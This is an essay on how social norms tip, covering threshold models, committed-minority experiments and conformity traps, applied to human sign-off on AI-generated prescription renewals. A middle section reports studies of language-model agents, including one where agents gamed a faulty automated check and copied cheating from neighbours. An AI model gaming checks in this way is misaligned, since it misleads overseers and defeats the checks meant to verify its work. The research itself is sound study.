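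*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes the history of norms as a "punctuated equilibrium", with long periods of no change and occasional bursts in which a new norm rapidly displaces the old one. Between bursts, norms respond slowly to incentives. For example, in the early 1960s the United States changed its social security rules so that people who retired at any age between 62 and 65 could expect essentially the same total benefits, but retirements kept peaking at 65 until well into the 1990s.

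Chance also affects which norm a community adopts, so similar communities that rarely interact can settle on different ones. Young calls this "local conformity/global diversity". His best evidence is a survey of several thousand farms in Illinois where landowners and tenants split the harvest. Over 98% of these contracts gave the tenant a half, three-fifths or two-thirds. The custom was a half in the north of the state and one of the larger shares in the south. In one northern county nearly every contract was for a half, although the best land was almost twice as productive as the worst. Farms in different regions often had quite different contracts even when their soil was essentially the same.

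Medicine has its own local customs. Rates of caesarean sections and tonsillectomies vary widely across the United States, even after researchers account for cost and available technology. Young cites evidence that doctors respond more readily to local opinion leaders than to professional guidelines or clinical trials. He adds that there may be a good reason for the variation, since doctors become skilled at whatever treatment is common in their area. Either way, a national average for sign-off could be misleading. An average of 50% might mean that half the doctors in every hospital read their renewals, or that all the doctors do in half the hospitals and none do in the rest.

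The Illinois contracts also show that uniform behaviour can hide large differences in people's circumstances. Owners of excellent land and owners of poor land signed the same contract because it was customary. Similarly, we could not infer much from near-universal sign-off about how many doctors were content with it and how many would stop if one more colleague did.

### Who sees whom

Granovetter's basic model assumes that each person can see what everyone else is doing, has a fixed threshold, and always acts on it. None of these assumptions fits sign-off well. Doctors rarely see whether their colleagues read what they sign, so many can stop reading before anyone reacts. Thresholds may also change. Bicchieri's experiments with charity donations suggest that seeing other people take shortcuts makes shortcuts seem less wrong. If so, each departure from the norm lowers the thresholds of those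 who notice it, and the norm is more fragile than a single survey of thresholds would indicate.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated 100 groups of 100 people using Granovetter's critical case, in which thresholds have an average of 25 and a spread of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. They then let people sometimes act before their threshold was reached, or fail to act after it was, with an average error rate of about 3%. With these errors, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds.

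Small errors have this effect because they bridge gaps between people's thresholds. In the crowd that stalled after one broken window, one person joining by mistake would be enough to restart the riot. The equivalent among doctors might be someone who doesn't object to reading renewals but skips a batch on a terrible morning. In groups of 1,000, the simulated cascades finished within 10 rounds, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable. If real doctors are like this, a large hospital network can't count on a gap in its thresholds to protect sign-off for long, though a small practice might.

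The remaining assumption, that everyone observes everyone, matters just as much. Granovetter gave the example of a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100 where 48 people are rioting. He would stay out if he weighted everyone equally. But suppose he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and he counts each friend double. Then he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter's team added them to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result in most of the settings they tried was a single rioter, because the next person in line often wasn't paying enough attention to the first.

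Clustering, where people's contacts mostly know one another, can stall a cascade in the same way. Macy and Evtushenko point out that someone who would act if they could see the whole group may see too little activity nearby to do so. If half the hospitals in a country had dropped sign-off, a doctor in a close-knit practice where everyone still read their files might feel no pressure to change. Boudourides shows that such pockets can last. If each of several weakly linked groups could be in either a high or a low state, every combination of states is stable, so two groups have at least four stable combinations and ten have at least 1,024. Stronger links between the groups eventually make the mixed combinations impossible.

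*Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes a "cascade window" in random networks, a range in the number of connections within which change can spread. With too few connections, influence can't travel, and with too many, one person's change is too small a part of what each neighbour sees to push anybody over their threshold. A doctor who follows three colleagues may drop a norm when one of them does, while a doctor who follows 50 will hardly notice.

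Dense networks can delay a change and then make it harder to undo. Young describes a survey that asked about 500 women in rural Kenya whom they talked to about family planning. In the areas with isolated villages and little market activity, women whose contacts mostly knew each other were less likely to use contraception than women in looser networks when fewer than about 71% of their contacts used it, and more likely above that level. Like-minded women may have sought each other out, which could also explain the pattern. But if density does have this effect, a tight-knit medical profession would keep human sign-off longer than a scattered one, and would be harder to persuade to restore it once most of its members had given it up.

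## How large must a committed minority be?

A cascade in Granovetter's model needs somebody to start it, and a committed minority can do that. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) observes that in most models, once a group reaches agreement, the agreement is permanent unless there is a committed minority. Much of the research on how large a minority must be to break an agreement uses a game about names, which are close to pure convention.

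### The naming game

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) simulates a version with two words. The computer repeatedly picks one person at random to speak and another to listen. The speaker says a word they know, choosing at random if they know both. If the listener already knows the word, both people drop any other word. If not, the listener adds it and keeps the old one. Committed people speak and listen like everyone else but never change their word.

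Suppose the doctors in a practice all call a repeat prescription a "refill", except for Ruth, who always says "renewal". The first few conversations might go like this:

1. Ruth says "renewal" to Tom. The word is new to him, so he now has both.
2. Mei says "refill" to Tom. He knows that word, so he drops "renewal", and Ruth is back where she started.
3. Ruth says "renewal" to Tom again, and then to Mei. Each of them now has both words.
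4. Tom speaks to Mei and happens to pick "renewal". Mei knows it, so both of them drop "refill".
5. Sam, who has only ever said "refill", says it to Tom, who adds it and has both words again.

In the fourth conversation, Mei switched to Ruth's word when Ruth wasn't there. A minority needs many conversations like that one, and they are rare at first, because a person has to hear the new word twice without hearing the old one in between. If 5% of a large profession says "renewal" and almost everyone else says "refill", a doctor who has just picked up "renewal" is about 19 times as likely to hear "refill" next as to hear "renewal" again.

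### What happens at 10%

Xie and colleagues also wrote equations for a very large population in which anyone can talk to anyone. Let *p* be the committed share, *A* the share of converts who know only the new word, *B* the share who know only the old word, and *M* the share who know both. Then *B* changes at the rate

−*AB* + *M*² + *MB* − *pB*.

The first and last terms count people who pick up the new word from converts and from the committed. The middle terms together give the net number of people who knew both words and returned to using only the old one.

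With 5% committed, the equations settle with about 89% of the population still knowing only the old word and fewer than 1% fully converted. The equations also have an unstable balance point, at which about 45% know only the old word. As the committed share rises, the stable and unstable points move towards each other, like the two lower crossings in Granovetter's crowd. They meet when the committed share reaches 9.79%, with about 65% of the population still knowing only the old word. If the committed share is any larger, the proportion who know only the old word falls to zero.

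In a finite group the committed minority always wins eventually, because nobody can persuade its members and chance will eventually convert everyone else. If the minority is below 10%, the time to consensus grows exponentially with the size of the group, so doubling the population roughly squares it. Above 10%, the time grows with the logarithm of the size, so going from a thousand people to a million only about doubles it. So Ruth might eventually rename refills in a practice of six, but if 5% of a national profession tried the same thing, success could take longer than the profession is likely to exist.

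### An experiment with people

The simulated people in this game have no reason to prefer one word to another. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested real people with money at stake. They recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. The software repeatedly paired two members at random, and both typed a name for the face at the same time. Each earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero.

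Players then saw what their partner had typed. They didn't know who the partner was or how large the group was, and nobody paid them to get the whole group to agree, but every group settled on a single name. Once a group had done so, allowing for two stragglers, several confederates of the researchers began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the end. Ordinary players couldn't tell who the confederates were. Confederates made up between 15% and 35% of a group.

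The researchers ran the groups in five pairs, each with one minority below 25% and one at or above it. When the minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the final round, and converts tended to go back to the old one. When it was 25% or more, a majority of the other players adopted the new name every time. Minorities of 25% to 27% converted between 72% and 100% of the other players, and a minority of 31% converted all of them. In one pair, the successful minority had one more member than the failed one.

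This is good evidence that these groups had a tipping point, but only rough evidence of where it was. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%, a difference of one person in a group of 24, so the threshold could have been anywhere in between. There were also only ten groups, and each had different players, whose habits may also have differed.

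### Why memory matters

Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model that differs from the naming game only in how ordinary players choose a name. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, ordinary players pick at random from the words they know. In this model, each one remembers the last *M* names that partners used and says whichever was most common, a rule that Young's model of conventions also uses.

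A simple example shows why this produces a threshold. Suppose a player remembers the last 12 names she heard and switches to the new name once it makes up at least seven of them. At first only the confederates use it. If they make up 15% of the people she meets, the chance that seven or more of her last 12 partners were confederates is about 1 in 1,500. If they make up 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Adding ten percentage points to the minority therefore makes early conversions about twenty times as common. Each convert then uses the new name with other players, who remember it, and if conversions come fast enough, more players convert before the first ones have switched back.

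With a memory of 12, the simulated threshold was 24.2% for populations from 1,000 to 100,000. Centola and colleagues show in their supplementary material that the threshold rises with memory. It reaches 40% when players remember 100 names, because each player must have heard the new name more than 50 times before adopting it. With a memory of four, the threshold is lower than 24.2% but still above 10%. Replacing random choice with counting is therefore enough to raise the critical mass from about 10% to about 24%.

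The model correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. The researchers estimated memory length from earlier experiments on the same website and then checked it against the players in this one, so the close match between the predicted and observed thresholds is reassuring but not a fully independent test.

The estimated threshold also depends on how long a trial lasts, and stopping too early makes the estimate too high. In simulations, minorities of between 25% and 30% sometimes had not yet succeeded after 45 rounds, the average length of the real trials, but nearly all of them had after 100 rounds.

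Centola and colleagues warn that 25% "is not expected to be a universal value". Real people may be attached to what they already do. When the simulated players valued the established name twice as highly as the alternative, a committed minority could still win if it was slightly larger. When they valued the alternative twice as highly, a minority of less than 10% was enough, because a higher value can make up for a lower success rate. An option worth 2 that has worked in 40% of recent encounters has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for an option worth 1 that has worked in 60%.

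### From 0.3% to 40%

Published estimates of the critical mass vary more than a hundredfold. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, cite estimates of 30% from studies of women in corporate leadership and about 40% from related work, as well as an analysis of changing usage in English and Spanish in which minorities of 0.3% prevailed. These studies don't all measure the same thing. The women on a company's board, for instance, aren't necessarily committed to any alternative. But even models of a single game give very different answers, for reasons that are relevant to real groups.

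One reason is what people do with the old word after learning a new one. In the standard game, two people who succeed in using the same word always drop the other. Iacopini and colleagues sometimes let them keep both. They simulated the game among 327 pupils at a French high school, using face-to-face contacts recorded by wearable sensors. Pupils talked in groups of two to five, and a group could agree on a word only if every listener already knew it. When groups that could agree did so about a third of the time, a single committed pupil, 0.3% of the school, converted everybody in 95% of the simulations. When they always agreed, the lone pupil made no progress.

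Perhaps surprisingly, pupils who are slower to settle on a word are easier to convert. A pupil who hears the old word and keeps both will still sometimes say the new one, so the committed pupil's efforts add up instead of being wiped out by the next conversation. If people almost never settle, however, both words survive indefinitely. In Centola's model, by contrast, a long memory protects the old convention, because it takes more evidence to outweigh what people remember. Whether resistance to change helps or hurts a minority therefore depends on whether people refuse to try the new convention or only refuse to give up the old one.

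The effect of conversation size is also complicated. In the same model, committed minorities of 1% or 3% did better when people talked in pairs or in groups of 40 than in groups of five. A larger group is less likely to consist entirely of people who know the new word, but when it does, one agreement converts the whole group.

How active committed people are may matter more than how many there are. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, modelled a population whose members differed in how likely they were to communicate. A committed minority drawn from the most active communicators could overturn the existing consensus with about a tenth as many people as one drawn at random. Partisan divisions in the population made the consensus harder to overturn.

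Movement has an effect of about the same size. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates people who copy whatever most of their neighbours have been doing. Committed people needed to make up about 25% of the population when they stayed put, but only roughly a tenth of that when they occasionally swapped places with a neighbour. Longer memories raised the threshold, and longer simulations lowered it so far that in most settings the minority always won eventually. By analogy, a locum doctor who never reads renewals and works in a different practice each month might do more to spread the habit than several who stay in one place.

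The size of a critical mass therefore depends on the population, how its members make decisions, who is in contact with whom, and the length of time involved. Popular accounts of the experiment tend to quote the 25% figure without these conditions, so readers can't tell where it applies.

### Populations of AI agents

Researchers have recently run the same game with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as the players. Each player, or agent, is a copy of the model with its own record of past rounds. Researchers can vary one thing at a time far more cheaply in these experiments than in experiments with people.

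In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, groups of 24 or 48 agents chose between letters of the alphabet, scoring 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The groups formed conventions without being told to. Committed agents, which always gave the other letter, then joined the groups. The critical mass ranged from 2% with one version of Meta's Llama model to 67%, a majority, with an older version. With a third version, one of the conventions collapsed without any committed agents.

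The critical mass also depended on which letter was already in place. Groups starting from scratch tended to settle on certain "strong" letters, and dislodging a strong letter took more committed agents than dislodging a weak one. This strength often didn't show in an agent's first round. Agents of one model picked Q and M about equally often with no history, but after two particular failed rounds they chose M 85% of the time, and after the same rounds with the letters swapped they chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this accumulated as the agents played each other, and testing one agent alone would not have revealed them.

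Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass for many pairs of conventions and found the same lopsidedness. In one pair, 3% of agents could shift a population from the first convention to the second, but shifting it back took more than 63%. A convention's stability therefore has to be judged against a particular alternative. The critical mass also changed with population size until the population was fairly large. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that group size changes collective behaviour in a non-linear way that differs from model to model.

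Letters carry no values, but De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opinions on social and political questions. They repeatedly told an agent what all the others thought and asked which side it supported. Let *m* be the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent picked the first opinion closely followed

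½{1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]},

where *h* is the model's own leaning on the question and *β* is how strongly it follows the majority. If *β* is greater than one and the leaning is weak enough, the group can get stuck on either side. This is Boudourides's condition for hysteresis in another form.

In their example of hysteresis, the researchers used 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 that leaned towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". They added 35 agents that always chose "biological sex classification", about 41% of the enlarged group. The original agents switched to that option and kept choosing it after the researchers removed the 35. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, where the model's leaning was stronger, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

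In a broader test from August 2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) put twelve small, openly available models through a set of classic experiments. Eleven of them reached the stage that tested committed minorities of 10% to 40%. Two models tipped at 20%, and five needed 30% or 40%. Two formed conventions that no minority of the sizes tested could overturn, and two formed no convention. None tipped between 21% and 25%, as the human groups had, but this may be partly because every threshold the benchmark reports is a multiple of ten percentage points.

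The benchmark gives a better reason not to treat these agents as stand-ins for people. Copies of several models agreed on a name in the first round because they all favoured the same item on the list. When each agent saw the list in a different order, most groups still converged, but more slowly. Some models' training data may also have included descriptions of the human experiments. The results do support the general idea of a critical mass, because most of these populations had one, but they also suggest that its size in one kind of population can't be used to predict its size in another.

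### When breaking the rule pays

The conventions discussed so far have been arbitrary, and nobody gains by being the first to abandon one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a rule that AI agents had a reason to break. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty automatic check that honest work could not pass. The instructions prohibited cheating and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

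In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work, the researcher planted a single cheat. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the following round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the final share to 12%. In smaller teams, labelling a cheat as rejected reduced copying but didn't stop it.

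One agent in 256 is 0.4%, far below the critical mass in the standard naming game. The difference is probably that these agents weren't trying to match anyone. Cheating got their work past the check whatever the others did, so a neighbour's example only had to show them how to cheat, or suggest that it was acceptable. But cheating hadn't taken over any network by the end, and on a second task none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Most of these experiments also used a single model, and another, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty check in all 84 of its trials, even after seeing a teammate get away with cheating. An instruction to get a person's approval before acting is also a rule that agents can gain by breaking whatever the others do, and how consistently they follow it may depend heavily on the model and the task.

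### From names to sign-off

A doctor who stops reading prescription renewals is more like Vaid's agents than like Centola's players. In Centola's naming experiment, anyone who switched too early lost 10 cents each time. The doctor saves several minutes a day as soon as she stops, even if all her colleagues keep reading. Models of this kind leave out the forces that might keep her reading. Shymanski and colleagues note that their simulated people have no values, face no punishment for non-conformity, and have no beliefs about what others think is right or any sense that a rule is legitimate.

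These omitted factors have opposite effects on the critical mass. If people gain more by skipping the work than by doing it, the simulations with unequal payoffs suggest that a minority of less than 10% might be enough. If colleagues punish the first people who skip it, the minority might have to be much larger, or might never form. Nobody has measured the net effect for doctors or any other group that supervises AI, so there is no good reason to pick 25% over 5% or 50%.

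The experiment also made behaviour perfectly visible, since each player saw what the other had typed. If a quarter of a doctor's colleagues had stopped reading but she noticed only one case in five, she would think 5% had stopped. Openly delegating a decision to software is much easier to see, as when a clinic advertises renewals within a minute.

It is also unclear whether the percentage should be of people or of encounters. In Centola's model, people respond to the share of their recent encounters that followed the new norm, which equals the minority's share of the population only because everyone mixes evenly. A pharmacist who gets a third of her prescriptions from one telehealth company meets that company's practice a third of the time, even if it employs only 1% of the doctors in the state. Counting doctors would miss this, just as counting activists would miss how much they talk in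 Mistry and colleagues' simulations.

In the laboratory, the confederates risked nothing by repeatedly typing "Mary", and no equally stubborn group defended the old name. A doctor who openly refuses to read prescription renewals risks her licence, and most people in her position would give up or go quiet. A software product with no review step is more like the confederates, since it will send every prescription the same way however much anyone disapproves. But its owner can withdraw it, and a regulator can force the owner to do so, while the naming game has no such check.

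The finding most likely to carry over to sign-off is that a committed minority has little visible effect until it reaches a threshold. Groups with minorities of up to 21% ended the experiment almost unchanged. If sign-off works at all like this, a fifth of clinics could hand renewals to software for years with hardly any others following, and that would be little evidence that the norm was safe.

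## Why do groups keep a norm that most members no longer want?

The players in Centola's experiment had no reason to prefer "Mary" to any other name, so a group that kept its old name lost nothing. Norms can also persist after people no longer have reasons to want them. Suppose the software for prescription renewals improves until nearly every doctor in a hospital thinks reading its output is a waste of time, and they all know that the others think so too. They might still keep reading it. In laboratory experiments, some groups in a similar position kept up the old behaviour until the experiment ended.

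### Blue and green

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round a computer paired the members at random, and each person chose blue or green. According to an earlier draft, *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (2017), everyone at first earned 30 units for choosing blue and 20 for choosing green, with each unit worth three cents. Every group settled on blue.

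Preferences then began to change. In each round, anyone who still preferred blue had a 10% chance of permanently switching their preference to green, which reversed the two payoffs. Everyone knew this rule. On average, a majority preferred green by round 8, and 96% did by the final round, round 31.

When two partners chose different colours, both lost units, and the one with the rarer choice lost more. In the baseline condition, each lost four units for every group member who had chosen the other colour. The first person to try green therefore lost 76 units and finished the round with −46, when she could have had 20 by choosing blue. Her partner lost only four. Similarly, the first doctor to openly stop reading renewals would face the licensing board alone, while the tenth could point to nine others.

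All six baseline groups kept choosing blue until the end. A few members occasionally tried green, but never more than three at once. Each group would have earned more if everyone had switched to green together in round 8. Andreoni and colleagues call this a conformity trap.

### When switching pays

The payoffs determine how many others must choose green before a person who prefers it gains by choosing it too. Let *f* be the share of the others choosing green, *b* the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers, and *p* the maximum penalty, which a person pays when everyone else has chosen the other colour. If she chooses green, she meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *f* and then pays *p*(1 − *f*), so her expected penalty is *p*(1 − *f*)². If she chooses blue, her expected penalty is *pf*² and she gives up *b*. Green is at least as good when

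*b* ≥ *p*(1 − *f*)² − *pf*² = *p*(1 − 2*f*),

which rearranges to

*f* ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*.

The right-hand side is the group's tipping point. In the baseline, *b* is 10 and *p* is 76, so the tipping point is 43%. In another condition, the researchers raised the benefit to 30, which lowered the tipping point to 30%. In a third, they kept the benefit at 10 but cut the maximum penalty to 19, which lowered the tipping point to just under 24%, though they report it as 23%. If the benefit equaled the maximum penalty, the tipping point would be zero and nobody would need to wait for anyone else.

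This calculation covers a single round, but somebody who switches early may also hope to hurry the others along. Andreoni and colleagues write *γ* for the number of rounds by which a person expects her own switch to bring the change forward. Each of those rounds is worth *b* to her, so her individual threshold is

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + *γ*) × *b*/*p*.

Granovetter's model takes people's thresholds as given, whereas this one derives them from incentives and beliefs. In the baseline, a person who expects to have no influence waits until 43% have switched, while one who expects to speed up the change by three rounds waits until 24% have. To go first, she must expect to save at least 6.6 rounds (*γ* ≥ 6.6), because she gives up 66 units in that round and gains 10 for each round saved. With the lower penalty, she only needs to expect to save 0.9 rounds.

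The researchers estimated from people's choices that *γ* averaged 1.73, with a standard deviation of 1.91. If *γ* followed a bell curve, as they assume, only about one in 200 people who preferred green would have gone first in the baseline, compared with two in three under the lower penalty. Small differences in incentives can therefore decide whether a change starts. In their simulations, groups almost always abandoned blue if the tipping point was below about 35%, and the chance fell quickly towards zero above that.

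The real groups behaved much as the model predicted. All six changed when the tipping point was 30%, and five of six did when it was 23%. Across the four conditions that varied the tipping point, the model correctly predicted the outcome for 23 of 24 groups, which matches the 96% success rate given in the version published in 2021. The researchers had fitted *γ* to the same experiment, which makes the model look more accurate, but it still did well when they fitted it to half the conditions and tested it on the rest. It also correctly predicted which of Centola's groups would tip.

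Predicting when a group will tip is harder. The six groups with a 30% tipping point had identical incentives but reached it in rounds 7, 9, 10, 14, 20 and 20.

### Setting the penalty themselves

In the fourth of these conditions, members chose the penalty. Each person picked a colour and decided whether their partner would lose one, four or seven units per opposing member if the two didn't match. If everyone had picked one unit, the tipping point would have been the same as in the low-penalty condition, where most groups changed. Instead, it averaged 40%, and only one group in six abandoned blue.

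The penalties rose over time, and people who wanted change helped to raise them. Among members choosing blue, those who privately preferred green set an average penalty of 3.12 units, slightly above the 2.74 set by those who preferred blue, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone loses while a change is half finished, so a person who doubts that it will succeed has a reason to discourage her partner from trying. Members who had just lost a lot from a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty.

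Strict enforcement is poor evidence that people believe in a norm. A doctor who thinks reading renewals is pointless may still report a colleague who skips them, because all the doctors in a practice face trouble when only some of them read renewals.

### What helped groups to change

Five further conditions kept the tipping point at 43% and tried other ways of helping groups out of the trap.

| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed |
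|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Immediate feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

(The researchers' later summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, puts the total for the poll and public information at ten groups out of twelve, one more than these counts.)

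Sixteen of the 30 groups in those five conditions changed, so the tipping point alone was a poor predictor of whether a group would change. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference to *γ*, which they estimate rose by 345% with the poll, 258% with public information and only 39% with immediate feedback. With six groups per condition, the gap between the poll and public information could easily be chance, but the gap between either of them and immediate feedback is less likely to be.

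The poll took place in round 14, when about three-quarters of members could be expected to prefer green. Members said which colour they would like the group to choose from then on, saw the totals, and then made their choices for the round. The result can't have surprised them much, since they all knew how fast preferences were changing. But members could know that most people wanted green without knowing whether they were about to choose it. The poll made the group's preferences common knowledge, because everyone saw the result at the same moment and knew that the others had seen it too. This gave each member a reason to expect the others to switch to green in that round.

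Members normally learned the group's totals one round late. Immediate feedback on behaviour mostly showed them sooner that nearly everybody was still choosing blue, and they made fewer attempts to start a change than in the baseline. The model in *norms and change* (2023) also implies that public information can loosen an outdated norm by creating common knowledge, and that this works better when the information is more precise and people care more about conforming.

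A government can sometimes create common knowledge by decree. *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021) describes how Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. At 4:50 a.m. on 3 September 1967, every driver had to stop and then move slowly across the road, and at 5:00 they drove on. Efferson considers the example almost too good, because drivers only want to be on the same side as everyone else and don't care which side. Doctors do care whether they have to read renewals, and they don't all want the same thing. Still, if a medical board announced a date after which doctors no longer had to read routine renewals, every doctor would have the same reason to expect the others to stop.

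In one condition, the researchers offered a bonus to the four people who had stuck longest with whichever colour won. Several people switched early in all six groups, but only three groups changed, perhaps because the bonus gave the next most willing people no reason to follow. Members of the three groups that didn't change earned an average of 15.7 units a round, compared with 19.9 in the baseline, where hardly anyone had tried to switch. Smaller groups changed more often than the baseline groups, but so slowly that they had the lowest average earnings of any condition.

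Across all conditions, the people who moved early tended to dislike conforming and to be more willing to take risks. Most of them would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout. *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* contrasts contrarians, who oppose whatever the majority is doing, with people who ignore social pressure and choose whatever is best for them. The latter will drop a norm that has stopped being useful, but possibly too late for the rest to follow. Contrarians already oppose the norm, so they can lead a population away from it sooner, and back to it if it becomes useful again.

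### A late start and a quick finish

Duffy and Lafky (2021), in *Social conformity under evolving private preferences*, ran a similar experiment with 288 students in groups of 12, but each person's payoff depended on the whole group's choices. A member who chose the option she preferred earned $9 multiplied by the share of the group that chose it. The other option paid at most $3 in groups with low pressure to conform and $6.43 in groups with high pressure. Everyone started out preferring the same option and ended up preferring the other.

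Under low pressure, all 12 groups switched to the new option. On average, a quarter of the members were choosing it after six to eight rounds, and the rest joined them about four rounds later. Under high pressure, two of the 12 groups never switched, even though they played the 20-round game twice. The other ten took nine or ten rounds to reach a quarter, but only one or two more to finish. So pressure to conform can make a norm look more secure than it is and make its collapse more sudden.

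By the same kind of calculation as before, the tipping point under high pressure was about 42%, almost identical to the baseline in the blue and green experiment. Yet most of the high-pressure groups changed, and none of the baseline groups did. Part of the reason is probably that going first cost less relative to the possible gain. Someone who moved alone in Duffy and Lafky's experiment gave up $5.68 in that round's payoff and stood to gain $2.57 for each round she brought the change forward. To come out ahead, she had to bring it forward by just over two rounds, compared with 6.6 in the blue and green experiment.

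Some people in this experiment switched before their own preferences had changed, because they could see which way the group was going. If sign-off collapsed in the same way, some of the doctors who stopped reading would still believe in sign-off.

Experiments differ on how much uncertainty about other people's preferences helps a norm last. Duffy and Lafky told half their groups that exactly one member's preference would change each round, and the other half that there was a 75% chance of this. Among groups with the same number of converts, the uncertainty made no significant difference. Duffy and Lafky contrast this with an experiment by Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020), whose participants chose between two options without knowing that the better choice for most of them would change halfway through. In that experiment, bad norms were more likely to last when people were unsure of one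 another's preferences and had strong incentives to make the same choice.

The two findings may be compatible. A known 75% chance gives people a fairly good idea of what the group wants. Participants in the "doors" experiment had no warning of any change, and Andreoni and colleagues suggest that many of them wrongly thought the majority still preferred the old option. All three experiments found that strong pressure to conform can preserve a norm that no longer serves the group. Mistakes about other people's views seem to make this problem worse, but the baseline groups had it even without those mistakes.

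### Opinion far ahead of behaviour

By the end of the baseline condition, nearly everyone preferred green, knew that the others did too, and chose blue anyway. Doctors could likewise go on reading renewals long after most of them privately thought it was pointless. If delegation to AI became more valuable every year, *b* would rise and the tipping point would fall. A well-publicised survey could then set off the norm's collapse, even if doctors had already guessed the results.

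The experiments differ from a hospital in two ways. A participant's choice of green always showed up in her partner's payoff or the group's totals, whereas a doctor can sign a renewal unread and nobody will know. A conformity trap might therefore stop doctors from openly handing decisions to software but do little to make them read what they sign. The experiments were also designed so that change was good for the group, and everyone affected by the choice took part in it. Patients have no say in what doctors expect of one another, and a trap that keeps doctors reading after they have lost interest might protect patients.

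Efferson adds that a norm may have no tipping point when people tie it to their identity. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some people valued not wearing a mask because it set them apart from those who did. In such cases, persuading one group can strengthen the opposite norm in the other. If family doctors came to see reading every renewal as what set them apart from telehealth companies, they might become more determined to keep reading each time a company delegated renewals to AI.

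## What happens when people hide their views and misjudge everyone else's?

The researchers told the players in the blue and green experiment how fast everyone's preferences were changing. But a doctor who thinks reading routine renewals is a waste of time has to guess what her colleagues think. Her main evidence is what they say and do in front of her, and some of that may be insincere.

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure. A doctor does this knowingly when she praises careful reading at a staff meeting but privately thinks it is pointless. Pluralistic ignorance is a shared error in which most members of a group misjudge what most members privately think. If most of the staff think careful reading is pointless but believe the others disagree, the whole staff shares this error without knowing it.

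Falsification produces pluralistic ignorance when people assume that what others say and do in public reflects their real views. In an essay from the late 1970s, the Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He has no strong feelings about the workers of the world and puts up the sign so that the authorities will leave him alone. But passers-by see another shop that seems to support the government, and many of them have put up their own signs for the same reason he did.

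Hiding one's views and misjudging other people's can also occur separately. The subjects of a hated government may all lie about what they think of it while knowing that everyone else is lying too. Honest people can misjudge their group if its loudest members are atypical. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) reviews prison studies in which guards and inmates both thought their own side was more hostile to the other than it was, partly because the hardliners on each side had made themselves its spokesmen.

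### Reputation against honesty

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987. He used the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why revolutions take people by surprise, and developed it further in his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*. In the book, a person deciding what to say in public considers three kinds of benefit. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome itself, such as whether the practice keeps its sign-off rule. Reputational utility comes from how others treat her for the position she takes. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she really thinks.

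In a large group, one voice has almost no effect on the outcome, so the intrinsic part drops out and she has to trade reputation against honesty. Let *x* be her private preference, from 0 for keeping the existing order to 1 for replacing it, and let *S* be the share of people she expects to oppose that order publicly. In the 1989 model, supporting the existing order is worth

*f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

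to her, and opposing it is worth

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*).

The functions *f* and *F* are the reputational rewards for taking each side. Each reward grows with the number of people on that side, because supporters approve of and keep company with one another. *N* is the satisfaction a person gets from being honest, which is greater when her public position is closer to her private one.

As *S* rises, opposition becomes more attractive until she switches. Like Andreoni and colleagues, Kuran derives each person's threshold from her motives. Those who most dislike the existing order have the lowest thresholds, because pretending to support it troubles them most. For the same reason, those who most favour it are the last to desert. Kuran points to supporters of the Shah of Iran who stood by him at great personal risk even after he had fallen.

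### Ten doctors

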